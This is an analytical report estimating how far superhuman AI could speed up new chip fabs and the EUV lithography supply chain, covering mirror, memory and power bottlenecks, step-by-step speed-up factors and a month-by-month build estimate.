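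Building extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines faster would also require more mirrors. The machines focus light with mirrors because glass lenses would absorb it, and Zeiss, a German optics company, is the only firm that makes these mirrors. ASML's 2025 annual report gives Zeiss's capacity as the limit on ASML's output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). Patel estimates that each machine needs about 18 mirrors, so building 65 machines a year takes almost 1,200 mirrors, and building 110 would take almost 2,000. Each mirror takes months to make. For the newest machines, Zeiss checks the mirror surfaces to a fraction of a nanometre in vacuum chambers that weigh more than 150 tonnes. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people at Zeiss do this work.

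Zeiss disputes that it will delay other companies. One of its executives said it could expand further if necessary (van Gerven, 2026), though it has delayed EUV machines before. Zeiss is adding the 25,000 square metres in Oberkochen in stages, and staff moved into one building in July, about four years after the groundbreaking (Zeiss, 2026). The company calls that building an office, so the four years are weak evidence of how long a new mirror workshop takes, although news reports presented them as a sign of how slowly Zeiss expands.

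A shortage this far up the supply chain can delay a fab even if the fab itself is built on schedule. Suppose a chipmaker orders more machines than Zeiss can supply with mirrors. If Zeiss took 18 months to add capacity and another six to make the mirrors (both figures are assumptions), and ASML took four to assemble the machine, it would leave the factory in month 28. The fast Taiwanese fab described earlier reaches handover in month 19, so it would wait at least nine months for that machine. Delivery would lengthen the wait, because ASML takes each machine apart, flies it to the customer, rebuilds it and tests it again, which Patel says takes many months.

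Zeiss is the best known of these suppliers. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes the light source, which fires a laser three times at each falling droplet of tin. The last pulse makes the tin emit light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Other parts move the wafer and the pattern in opposite directions at accelerations of about nine times gravity and must align them to within about a nanometre. Patel estimates that the machine depends on more than 10,000 suppliers in total. Other firms could learn to make what most of them sell, but finding the few that can't be replaced requires tracing the supply chain several levels down.

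A rival machine is unlikely to relieve the shortage soon. Several companies want to generate the light with particle accelerators, which are large and complicated. Patel thinks China may have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many of them. ASML's history supports his caution, since the company had EUV working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to make the machines reliable enough for mass production.

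Upgrading machines is a quicker way to raise output. ASML's current machine exposes up to 230 wafers an hour, and a version due in 2027 will expose 260. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that customers already own, which add capacity without new buildings.

### Memory, packaging and materials

The memory shortage may last longer than the processor shortage, even though memory has three large suppliers and processors have only one. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. CNAS reports that this memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so every extra gigabyte for AI takes three or four away from makers of phones, laptops and other products. Each new generation of processors also uses more of it. The amount of data that fits on a memory wafer used to rise every year, but it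 has barely improved over the past decade.

Ordinary memory is a poor substitute because it can't deliver data fast enough. Patel compares how much data each type can send through the same 13 millimetres or so of a processor's edge. A stack of the latest high-bandwidth memory has 2,048 connections, each making 10 billion transfers a second:

2,048 × 10 billion / 8 ≈ 2.5 trillion bytes a second.

Ordinary memory fits 64 to 128 connections into that space and moves at most about 128 billion bytes a second, a twentieth as much, so a processor using it would spend most of its time waiting for data.

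The immediate obstacle to making more memory is a lack of fab space. The manufacturers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, so in 2026 they have almost nowhere to install extra machines. A new fab takes them about two years to build, and Patel expects little new space before late 2027 or 2028. Micron has bought a fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips to get space sooner. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said that the shortage could last until 2030, and Micron's chief executive expects supply to remain well below demand for the foreseeable future. Both men profit from high prices, but their forecasts are supported by the market, where the prices of some types of memory rose by more than 600% in 2025.

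Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory chips into one working unit, shows how quickly a simpler shortage can ease. It limited AI chip output in 2023, but TSMC, whose packaging process nearly all major AI chips use, has since added a lot of capacity. An individual company can still run short when the industry as a whole has a reasonable supply. CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of packaging limits.

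Other machines and materials seem less restrictive, although the published evidence is thinner. Companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research sell the deposition and etching machines, and Patel considers their supply chains simpler than ASML's. Small inputs can still disrupt production. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* mentions an insulating film for chip packages made by a manufacturer of the flavouring MSG. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that China's control of critical raw materials and magnets would let it deliberately disrupt other countries' industry. The outage at TSMC's Arizona site showed that chip production also depends on purified gases. A failure in the supply of such inputs can stop production within days, but they rarely limit growth over several years, because a second gas plant or film factory is much easier to build than a second ASML.

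### Whether chips or electricity run out first

Rhodium Group says energy supply and transmission are the main limits on AI data centres outside China. CNAS says the main limit is chips, and quotes TSMC's C. C. Wei as saying that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer supply, not power. Buyers' behaviour fits the CNAS view better for 2026. Nvidia and Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and were refused. They would have had little reason to ask if their customers couldn't power the chips. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025, and by the end of that year the company was delaying maintenance to push them past 100%.

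Both accounts may be right about different companies. Microsoft was still most worried about energy in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. The two shortages are also linked, because a company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build fabs. Over several years, power should be easier to expand than chip output, because it has many more suppliers and can be generated with more than one technology. Patel says that Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, far less than a fab takes.

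Estimates of when the chip shortage will end have moved later. In April 2026 Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027. In October ASML reported that its customers expected to fall short of demand until at least 2028. Patel thinks that a lack of finished fab space will be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, and that the supply of EUV machines will become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, once chipmakers have built space for more of them.

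### From EUV machines to gigawatts

If EUV machines become the limit, their number caps the world's output of AI chips. Patel estimates that cap by counting passes, each of which exposes one layer across a whole wafer. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 patterned layers, of which about 20 use EUV. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 of these wafers, and therefore 1.1 million EUV passes. Memory and the 5-nanometre chips bring the total to about 2 million, which implies roughly five EUV passes per memory wafer.

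The number of working chips per wafer provides a check on Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. A wafer has room for about 64 chips of 800 square millimetres. If 45% of them work, as in the earlier yield example, it supplies 29. If a processor contains two such chips and draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt powers 500,000 processors. These need a million chips, or about 35,000 wafers. Patel's figure is higher, but it also covers central processors and networking chips that use the same process, so the two figures are compatible.

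| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machines shipped in 2026 | 65 | Company forecast |
| Wafer passes per machine per hour | 75 | Patel's estimate |
| Share of the time that a machine runs | 90% | Patel's estimate |
| Passes per machine per year | 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 | Calculation |
| Passes per gigawatt of AI chips | 2 million | Patel's estimate |
| Machines needed for one gigawatt a year | 2 million / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 | Calculation |
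| **Output that the 2026 machines could support** | **65 / 3.4 ≈ 19 gigawatts a year** | Calculation |

Machine speed is the least reliable input. ASML's figure of 230 wafers an hour is about three times Patel's 75, and using it would raise the result from 19 to 59 gigawatts. Manufacturers rate their machines at a standard exposure, but finer patterns need more light and therefore more time, and many machines in use are older and slower. These conditions probably explain the difference. Patel also leaves out future gains in speed. His figure seems closer to the average in a working fab, but if the true average is twice as high, every ceiling calculated from his figure doubles.

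Those 19 gigawatts add to yearly output for as long as the machines run. Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV machines in use in early 2026. At 3.4 machines per gigawatt, they could support 74 to 88 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else and installed in suitable fabs. He expects about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year. If ASML instead raised its output by 30% a year until 2030, there would be about 850 machines, enough for 250 gigawatts a year. The United States now uses a little under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so at that pace power could easily become the limit again.

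In the years after an intelligence explosion, the growth rate of chip output may matter more than its upper limit. Deliveries of 65, 85 and 110 machines would roughly double the number in use between early 2026 and the end of 2028. CNAS reports that the computing power of the AI chips produced has been more than tripling every year. Part of that growth came from better chip designs, and much of the rest came from diverting wafers from other products, which can't continue indefinitely.

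### Taking capacity from phones and computers

Existing fabs can switch to AI chips in months, while new ones take years to build. Switching can multiply AI chip output by at most 1/f, where f is the fraction of the capacity that AI chips already use. If that fraction is 20%, output can grow fivefold, but if it is 70%, output can grow only to about 1.4 times its current level.

Little of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity is left to divert to AI chips. Nvidia will have about 70% of it in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in the interview with Patel, and Google and Amazon also use the process for AI chips. Patel's interviewer roughly guessed that the process handles 150,000 wafers a month. That would be enough for about 33 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year if TSMC made nothing else on it, or about 23 gigawatts from Nvidia's share alone. The existing EUV machines could support far more,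 but many of them are used to make memory or chips on other processes. For now, 3-nanometre capacity therefore limits AI chip output more than the number of EUV machines does.

There is more room to shift memory capacity to AI, but estimates of how much conflict. CNAS says that AI accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a blog post by upcurious, puts AI's share of DRAM wafer capacity at 20% in 2026, and Patel says that consumer devices still take more than half of all memory. If the industry starts two million DRAM wafers a month, a 20% share would supply memory for about 28 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, close to what the 3-nanometre lines can match, while a 50% share would supply enough for 71 gigawatts, far more than they can match. The 20% figure seems more accurate for wafers, although the blog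 post is a weak source and CNAS may be measuring demand differently.

If memory output rose fivefold, AI chip output would rise by less, because processors would run out first. Using the 3-nanometre process alone, AI chip output could grow by a factor of at most 1.4. TSMC's newer 2-nanometre lines could add to that, but Patel says that the process suits only phone chips so far, and customers have reserved its capacity through 2028. If 2-nanometre capacity grew to match 3-nanometre capacity and AI chips used all of both, output would be about 2.9 times what Nvidia's share of the 3-nanometre lines produces. A sensible range for the increase is therefore a factor of 1.4 to 3, and companies would have to redesign their chips to reach the upper end.

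Prices are already shifting some memory away from phones and personal computers. CNAS cites forecasts that the phone market will shrink by 13% in 2026 and the personal computer market by 11%. Patel expects a much larger fall in phone sales, from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales would be cheap phones with little memory, so halving the number of phones would free much less than half of the memory phones use. Long-term contracts also slow the shift, because some capacity isn't for sale at any price until they expire.

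Older fabs could also supply chips. Chips from the 7-nanometre generation can be made without EUV machines, and TSMC may have about as much capacity for them as for 3-nanometre chips. Patel thinks companies might use this capacity if computing power became valuable enough. But the chips would perform worse than their raw speed suggests, because each one does less work and a large model has to be spread over more of them, with slow connections between them. These connections already make a big difference among newer chips. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors come from the same process generation, but Blackwell can be about 20 times as productive when both run the same large models at high speed.

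### Why chipmakers expand cautiously

TSMC and the main memory makers could relieve these shortages, but CNAS found that they invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as demand for AI rose after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. During the pandemic, customers had ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers had expanded to meet those orders before the demand disappeared. Memory makers have gone through many such cycles, and bankruptcies have reduced them from more than 20 significant companies in the 1990s to three.

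Their caution is reasonable for a firm that can't be sure of its customers. Let G be the profit from a new fab if demand lasts, L the loss if it doesn't, and p the probability that it lasts. Building pays on average only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L).

If the possible loss is twice the possible profit, a chipmaker needs to be more than 67% sure of making the profit. It must be surer still if the loss would bankrupt it. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told investors he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that a mistake would be a disaster for the company. TSMC also reserves wafers for customers with a steady record, such as Apple, even at lower prices.

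Suppliers that doubt their customers' forecasts plan for less capacity, and these reductions compound along the supply chain. Patel describes Nvidia planning for somewhat less than AI companies want, and its suppliers for less still, in some cases half. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each planned for 80% of what their customer asked for, Zeiss would prepare for 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the original demand. Expansion plans can also fail for lack of orders. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reports that ASML once wanted capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025. ASML shipped 44 standard ones that year, probably in part because chipmakers had cut their investment.

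Firm commitments from buyers can remove much of the risk that new capacity will stand idle, and they have begun to do so. ASML (2026) said in April that chipmakers were expanding faster because they had long-term agreements with their own customers. ASML had also lent Zeiss €1.91 billion by the end of 2025 and paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics. An AI developer with enough money could go much further. The roughly 3.5 EUV machines needed for each gigawatt of data-centre capacity added per year cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would add less than 3% to the total, so buyers who were certain of their demand could easily afford to pay ASML and Zeiss for capacity that might go unused.

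Money and certainty about demand would let suppliers start many expansions at once, without waiting for each customer to prove that its orders are real. Each mirror would still take just as long to make, and fabs would still take time to build. If that certainty comes only with the intelligence explosion, it will be too late to change the first year or two of output, which will depend on the fabs and machines that companies ordered before they were sure of demand.

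## Which delays superhuman AI could shorten

Superhuman AI would greatly speed up some parts of building a fab and barely speed up others. It might design a factory in days, but concrete would still take weeks to harden. Much of the work falls between these extremes. People do it by hand, often using unwritten skills, and forecasters disagree about how much AI could speed it up. Permits, machine building and transport also add delays.

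### Design, planning and fault-finding

Superhuman AI should most speed up thinking work, such as designing chips and fabs, scheduling deliveries and diagnosing repeated machine failures. In the scenario *AI 2027*, software research goes 50 times faster even though the AI has to wait for experiments. Factory design needs fewer experiments, so a similar speedup seems possible unless people insist on checking every drawing.

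Faster design would save little time directly, because design takes up little of the schedule. In the fast Taiwanese case, permits and design take six months before construction starts, so finishing both instantly would shorten the project from 31 months to 25. Better planning could save more time later, because an AI that tracked every pipe, tool and delivery could catch most of the conflicts that now force crews to redo finished work.

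Better chip designs could raise computing output without new fabs. Nvidia's A100 processor performs 312 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Patel puts its coming Rubin processor at about 5,000 trillion. Part of that sixteenfold gain comes from finer manufacturing and more silicon per processor, and the rest from design. Patel also claims, in Sequoia Capital's interview summary *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, that designing the AI model, its low-level software and the chip together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take six or seven independent doublings. AI companies have already achieved some of them, so the remaining gain is probably much smaller.

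An existing fab could produce the first improved chips about six months after the AI finishes the design, well before a new fab could produce any. Even a perfect design needs new masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine copies onto the wafer. The first wafers then take 14 to 20 weeks to pass through the fab, and the chips still have to be packaged and tested.

### AI that directs human workers

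Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing people better, before robots take over the work. The AI would watch and listen to workers through their phones and advise them in real time. It would also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought expects the full gain within a few years, so a fab begun on the first day of superhuman AI would get only part of it.

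The estimate multiplies three gains:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | In two studies of mostly manual jobs, the best workers produce 1.6 and 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | About 3 | In three studies, top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 | A guess about how many office workers would switch to manual work |
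| **Total** | **About 10** | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

Davidson and Hadshar define the "best" workers as those three standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 740 reaches if productivity follows a normal distribution. Coaching alone seems unlikely to bring the average worker up to that level, although an AI might also invent methods that no worker uses today. For firms they use two standard deviations, because AI can improve planning quickly but can't quickly replace old equipment. With the lower figures and no extra workers, the gain is 1.6 × 1.7 ≈ 2.7. With the higher figures and twice the workforce, it is 1.9 × 3.7 × 2 ≈ 14.

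The assumption that productivity is normally distributed can be disputed. If productivity had a fat tail, a few workers would be many times better than the rest, and an AI that taught everyone their methods would achieve much more. Measurements of manual work usually do look normal, and clear fat tails appear mainly in elite professions. But counting output can miss differences in error rates, which matter on a building site. Suppose that two crews join pipes equally fast, but one makes a fault in every hundred joints and the other in every ten thousand. In a fab with 100,000 connections, the first crew would leave 1,000 faults to find and the second would leave ten, yet their measured productivity would be the same. Nobody seems to have good data on how common such differences are among manual workers, so the objection makes the estimate less certain but doesn't show that it is too low.

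If construction output rose tenfold, a single fab would still go up less than ten times as fast, because a site has room for only so many workers and much of the extra output would come from additional people working on other projects. Better management would also add little in Taiwan, where TSMC's contractors are already among the best in the world. Construction there might still be up to twice as fast if each worker became more productive. American builders have more to learn. If they matched Taiwan's pace, construction would take 13 months instead of 24, and if each worker then became twice as productive, the total speed-up would be 24/13 × 2 ≈ 3.7.

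People would also have to accept wearing cameras and earpieces and doing what an AI tells them, an arrangement Cotra and Lee discuss in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could affordably replace people, but he doubts that people would put up with it. In *AI 2027*, displaced workers accept such jobs for very high pay. High pay would probably be enough to get workers to accept them on a single building site for a year or two.

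### Converting factories at wartime speed

*AI 2027* models its robot factories on the car plants that governments converted during the Second World War. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that a million superintelligences could manage a similar conversion about five times as fast, though they stress that they are very uncertain. At that speed, the three years Ford needed at Willow Run would become about seven months. Alexander's account of the same scenario shortens three years to one, which is only a threefold speed-up.

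*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects growth rates from before and during wartime mobilisation. The table's last two columns convert these rates into the time production would take to grow tenfold.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Years to grow tenfold, before | Years to grow tenfold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 10.3 | 2.2 |
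| American tanks | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| American synthetic rubber | None | 4.65 times | – | 1.5 |

Wartime mobilisation sped up tenfold growth in plane and tank production by a factor of 1.6 to 4.6. Human managers achieved this, which suggests that better management could achieve more. But most of the gain came from guaranteed orders and unlimited money, and AI chips already have eager buyers. Synthetic rubber is the closest parallel to chipmaking because the United States had to create the industry almost from nothing. That took four years, despite urgency and government money.

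Modern companies convert car plants faster than the wartime examples suggest. According to Denain and Rivière, Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production in eight months. A fivefold speed-up of Willow Run would therefore roughly match what good companies achieve today, which makes the scenario's schedule for robots easier to believe. Speeding up modern conversions fivefold would be much harder, because a plant would have to install and test its new machinery in about two months.

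None of this applies directly to fabs, since car plants have no cleanrooms or lithography machines. Denain and Rivière draw a similar contrast between chips and the precision gears in robot joints. Gear makers work to micrometres instead of nanometres and need no cleanroom, so a surge in demand could plausibly raise their output 10 to 30 times in about three years. The closest chipmaking equivalent to converting a plant is taking over an older fab, as Micron has done. This can save most of the construction time, but the new owner still needs machines.

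### More chips from existing fabs

Existing fabs could increase their output sooner than anyone could build new ones. Higher yield offers the largest gain. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of large AI processors work. If an AI found the causes of half the defects, the yield would rise to

e^(−8 × 0.05) ≈ 67%,

which is about 1.5 times as many working chips from the same wafers. Eliminating every defect would yield 2.2 times as many. The true gain would be smaller because chipmakers already sell many partly faulty chips after switching off the bad sections.

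The machines could also do more work. Patel estimates that an EUV machine runs 90% of the time, so perfect maintenance would add at most 11%. He also says ASML is raising the power of the light source from 500 watts to 1,000. Assuming exposure takes up half of a wafer's time in the machine, doubling the power would shorten the total time by a quarter and raise output by a third. Together with the higher yield, these gains would bring output to 1.5 × 1.11 × 1.33 ≈ 2.2 times today's level. But ASML has to build and install the new light source, and every other machine in the fab would have to keep up. For the first year, 1.2 to 1.7 times today's output seems more realistic.

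AI could also reduce the time that wafers spend in queues. If better scheduling and fewer breakdowns lowered V, the measure of irregularity in the queueing formula, from 0.25 to 0.1 at 90% utilisation, a wafer's total time in the fab would fall from 3.25 to 1.9 times its processing time. A 16-week cycle would shrink to about nine weeks. Monthly output would stay the same, but new designs would reach customers sooner and engineers would learn faster from test wafers.

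### Know-how that nobody has written down

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes sceptics who expect factory build times and regulations to hold back the economy just as a lack of computing power holds back AI research. They think the whole transition will take decades. One reason to take them seriously is that much of what chipmakers know isn't in any document an AI could read.

In a discussion with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Patel makes a similar point about Zeiss's mirrors. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and a flaw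 in any layer or a slight error in the curvature spoils it. Zeiss can't quickly train more people to make them.

Cotra and Lee report two replies from Cotra. Companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating a fab technician's work would be profitable. If they haven't, a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

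Her first reply depends on what happens before the intelligence explosion. Chipmakers keep their methods secret and may never share them with an AI developer. Lee also suspects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks, which would leave people to handle the unusual faults that produce the least training data. Her second reply is sound in principle, but each trial in a fab can take weeks.

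Even so, Lee's thought experiment assumes much harsher conditions than an intelligence explosion would create, because the experts would still be at work. The practical problem would be getting their knowledge to enough new sites, as TSMC found when it installed its tools in Arizona. An AI that had watched those experts could guide a hundred crews at once. New technicians would still need practice, so training might go several times faster, but not a hundred times faster. Firms that refused to share their knowledge would remain a serious obstacle.

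### Experiments that must follow one another

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible, but warn that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress much. It would still have to wait for experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. They don't estimate how long these delays would last.

Experiments take longest when each one depends on the result of the last. Suppose engineers are looking for the right temperature for a new process step among 64 options, and each test shows whether they need to go higher or lower. If they run one test at a time, each test halves the range, and they need six rounds. Seven simultaneous tests divide the range into eight parts, so they need only two rounds. With 63 tests, they need one. More wafers and machines can therefore reduce the waiting, but the total number of tests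 rises from 6 to 14 to 63. This also works only if the engineers know what to vary. When a test reveals an unexpected problem, they have to plan a new round.

AI could shorten the process further by learning more from each result. As an illustration, suppose that qualifying a new process takes six rounds, each with five weeks in the machines and three weeks of analysis, for a total of 48 weeks. An AI that analysed the results instantly would cut the total to 30 weeks. If it also needed only three rounds, the total would be 15 weeks, about a third of the original time. Needing fewer rounds can therefore save as much time as eliminating the analysis.

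Simulation is the most promising way to reduce the number of experimental rounds. An engineer who can calculate how a gas will react in a chamber may not need to test it. But the calculation needs accurate inputs, and nobody has completely measured the surfaces and impurities in a fab. An AI could use each real experiment to correct its simulation, so that later predictions need less checking, but the final process would still need testing on real wafers.

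A builder could avoid most of these experiments by copying an existing fab, as TSMC did in Arizona. Using the same suppliers would also avoid most of the delay with specialised materials, if they could produce enough. The fab would need to test gases or coatings from a new supplier on wafers before relying on them. Serial experiments should therefore delay a copied fab by months, but they could delay a new manufacturing process or a new kind of machine by years.

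### Precision machines, transport and permits

Expanding the supply of EUV machines is harder than copying a fab because precision machines need parts that only other precision machines can make. To produce more mirrors, Zeiss needs more polishing and measuring equipment, which must be built first. Patel points out that the United States struggled even to raise electricity supply growth from zero to 2% a year, although that industry's products are far simpler than EUV machines and it employs perhaps 100,000 people or more. Slow demand and permits probably explain part of that struggle, so it is weaker evidence of what suppliers could do with unlimited orders.

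Better control of polishing could let existing equipment produce more mirrors. Polishing a precision mirror means measuring the surface, removing a little material and measuring again. Suppose the surface starts with errors of 100 nanometres and must end with errors of 0.1 nanometres. If each pass removes half the remaining error, the work takes ten passes. If an AI predicted the effect of each pass well enough to remove 90%, it would take three. These numbers are illustrative, and the coating would still take time to apply, but a threefold speed-up doesn't require new physics. ASML's existing plan for faster assembly would already give a 1.4-fold speed-up without superhuman AI.

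Most of the delay in delivering an EUV machine comes from rebuilding and retesting it, since transport takes little time. An AI could guide less experienced technicians through the work and diagnose faults as they appeared. ASML could also skip some tests in its own factory and run them only at the customer's site, though it might then find a fault far from the people who could fix it. These changes might make delivery two or three times faster.

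Permitting delays could shrink anywhere from hardly at all to almost completely, depending far more on governments than on what AI can do. An AI could write an application in an hour, but it couldn't shorten a consultation period set by law. A government could remove the wait by waiving the rules, as the US and China do in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*.

### Physical processes that take their own time

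Chemistry or heat limits the speed of some processes. Builders usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, although they can use faster-setting mixes or precast parts. Some films in a chip grow roughly one layer of atoms at a time, with a pause after each layer for gas to react. A machine can treat many wafers at once, which raises output but doesn't speed up any single wafer. In a fab with a 16-week cycle, about five weeks are processing time, so even perfect scheduling could make the cycle only about three times faster, and any further speedup would require a different process.

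Reliability tests show how engineers already get around natural delays. Nobody can wait ten years to find out whether a chip lasts ten years, so engineers heat it to make it age faster. A standard formula gives the acceleration:

acceleration = e^[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)],

where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, E is the energy that the failure process needs and k is Boltzmann's constant. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C. A common test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, therefore represents almost nine years of use.

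At 150°C the acceleration factor would be about 260, and 300 hours of testing would be enough. But the extra heat might cause failures that never happen in normal use, or hide ones that do. An AI that understood the causes of failure better could choose harsher tests safely. A buyer who urgently needed computing power could also install chips before the tests ended and replace any that failed. Reliability testing shouldn't add more than a few weeks.

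### Ways around the present supply chain

If ASML and its suppliers can't expand quickly, superhuman AI might try to do without them. The fastest alternative is to make AI chips in the older 7-nanometre fabs. In Patel's interview, the host suggested that this capacity might add 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips, with each wafer about half as productive. Patel expects a much larger loss because moving data takes time. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second inside a chip, at about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and at about a tenth of that between racks. The Chinese company DeepSeek was already dividing one model among 160 processors more than a year before the interview, and weaker chips would need even more of these slow connections.

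Advanced packaging can recover some of the performance lost by using older chips, because it puts more chips close together. Tesla's Dojo joined 25 chips into a unit the size of a whole wafer, although it had no room for high-bandwidth memory. Suppose that 7-nanometre capacity equals 3-nanometre capacity and that each 7-nanometre wafer provides 10–50% as much useful computing as a 3-nanometre wafer. Using all the older capacity would then add 10–50% to the computing that the 3-nanometre lines could produce. Companies would need new designs, masks and packaging lines, as well as more memory, which is already scarce. They could make the switch in about a year without new lithography machines, but it would leave fewer chips for cars, phones and other products.

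A new kind of lithography would take longer. Substrate, an American start-up whose chief executive hopes to disrupt TSMC, wants to use X-rays (Stratechery interview, October 2025). A company that built such a machine would still have to make it reliable, produce it in large numbers and develop a manufacturing process around it. ASML spent five to seven years on this stage with EUV, so even a threefold speed-up would leave about two years. Electron beams can already draw very fine patterns without a mask, but they draw them point by point. If an electron-beam machine took ten hours to pattern one layer on a wafer, it would take 750 of these machines to match one EUV machine that patterns 75 wafers an hour.

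An AI developer could also try to build EUV machines itself by hiring ASML's staff and paying ASML's suppliers more. It would then compete with ASML for the same mirrors, so the world would gain few machines at first. Buying ASML, or paying it to expand, would keep its working factories and experienced teams together. Copying ASML makes sense mainly if the company refuses to sell or its government blocks the sale.

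New kinds of computing hardware might avoid leading-edge lithography altogether. Optical processors, for example, calculate with light and can use much larger features than modern transistors. They would still need electronic memory and control chips, and nobody makes optical processors at anywhere near the scale of today's AI processors. A more radical possibility is large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing, which Chan and colleagues mention as a technology that an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades. In an exchange with Lee, Cotra imagines AI systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee replies that such a technology could take decades to develop.

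These tiny machines would bypass most of the delays in building fabs, and experiments on them might take hours instead of weeks. But nobody knows how to make them, and even a working one would still have to produce useful computers. They are the main reason to assign some probability to a gap much shorter than any fab construction schedule would suggest, but they can't be used to estimate how much faster the steps of an ordinary project would go.

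### Plausible speed-up factors

The factors in the table apply to whole steps, including any waiting within them. The estimates are for a builder with enough money, main suppliers that cooperate and a fab that copies a process already in use. All are rough judgements, because nobody has observed superhuman AI at work in a factory.

| Delay | What sets it | Low factor | High factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
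| Chip and factory design | Thinking and checking | 5 | 50 | The work is digital, but people may insist on approving it |
| Permits | Laws and officials | 1 | 10 | AI can't shorten legal waiting periods, but governments can |
| Construction and tool installation in Taiwan | Crews, space and deliveries | 1.2 | 2 | Crews are already experienced and work around the clock |
| Construction and tool installation in the United States | The same, plus inexperience | 1.5 | 3.7 | AI could help builders match Taiwan's pace and then improve on it |
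| Training specialists | Undocumented know-how and practice | 1.5 | 5 | AI can guide many people at once, but they still need practice |
| Making EUV machines and mirrors | Precision equipment and specialists | 1.4 | 3 | ASML already plans the low figure, and better control could reduce polishing passes |
| Delivering and reassembling machines | Reassembly and testing | 1.2 | 3 | Flights are short, and guidance could speed up the rest |
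| Qualifying the process | Rounds of experiments | 1.5 | 3 | Faster analysis gives the low figure, and fewer rounds give the high one |
| Passing wafers through the fab | Queues and processing | 1.2 | 3 | Scheduling can remove queues but not processing time |
| Raising yield and output to full volume | Fault-finding, test wafers and tool deliveries | 1.5 | 4 | AI can find faults quickly but must wait for wafers and tools |
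| Reliability tests | Ageing of materials | 1 | 3 | Hotter tests are faster but can mislead |
| Concrete curing and film growth | Chemistry and heat | 1 | 1.5 | Other materials and ready-made parts save some time |

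## A worked estimate in months, set beside the published ones

A new fab in Taiwan could finish its first production wafers about 25 months after superhuman AI arrives if the AI helps builders only a little, and after about 12 months if it helps them a lot. A supply chain that AI designed from scratch would probably take longer, at nearly four years. These totals come from dividing today's build times by the speed-up factors above. They assume that no work on the fab begins before superhuman AI arrives, that the builder has as much money as it can use, and that the countries involved are at peace.

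### The first wafers from a new fab

The estimate starts from the 31-month Taiwanese schedule. AI would speed up design much more than permits, and process qualification more than tool installation, so the estimate lists all four separately. The splits are assumptions: two months for design and four for permits before construction, then four months each for installing the remaining tools and qualifying the process.

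| Step | Months today | Little help | Large help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 2 / 5 = 0.4 | 2 / 50 = 0.04 |
| Permits | 4 | 4 / 1 = 4.0 | 4 / 10 = 0.4 |
| Construction until handover | 13 | 13 / 1.2 = 10.8 | 13 / 2 = 6.5 |
| Remaining tool installation | 4 | 4 / 1.2 = 3.3 | 4 / 2 = 2.0 |
| Process qualification | 4 | 4 / 1.5 = 2.7 | 4 / 3 = 1.3 |
| First production wafers pass through | 4 | 4 / 1.2 = 3.3 | 4 / 3 = 1.3 |
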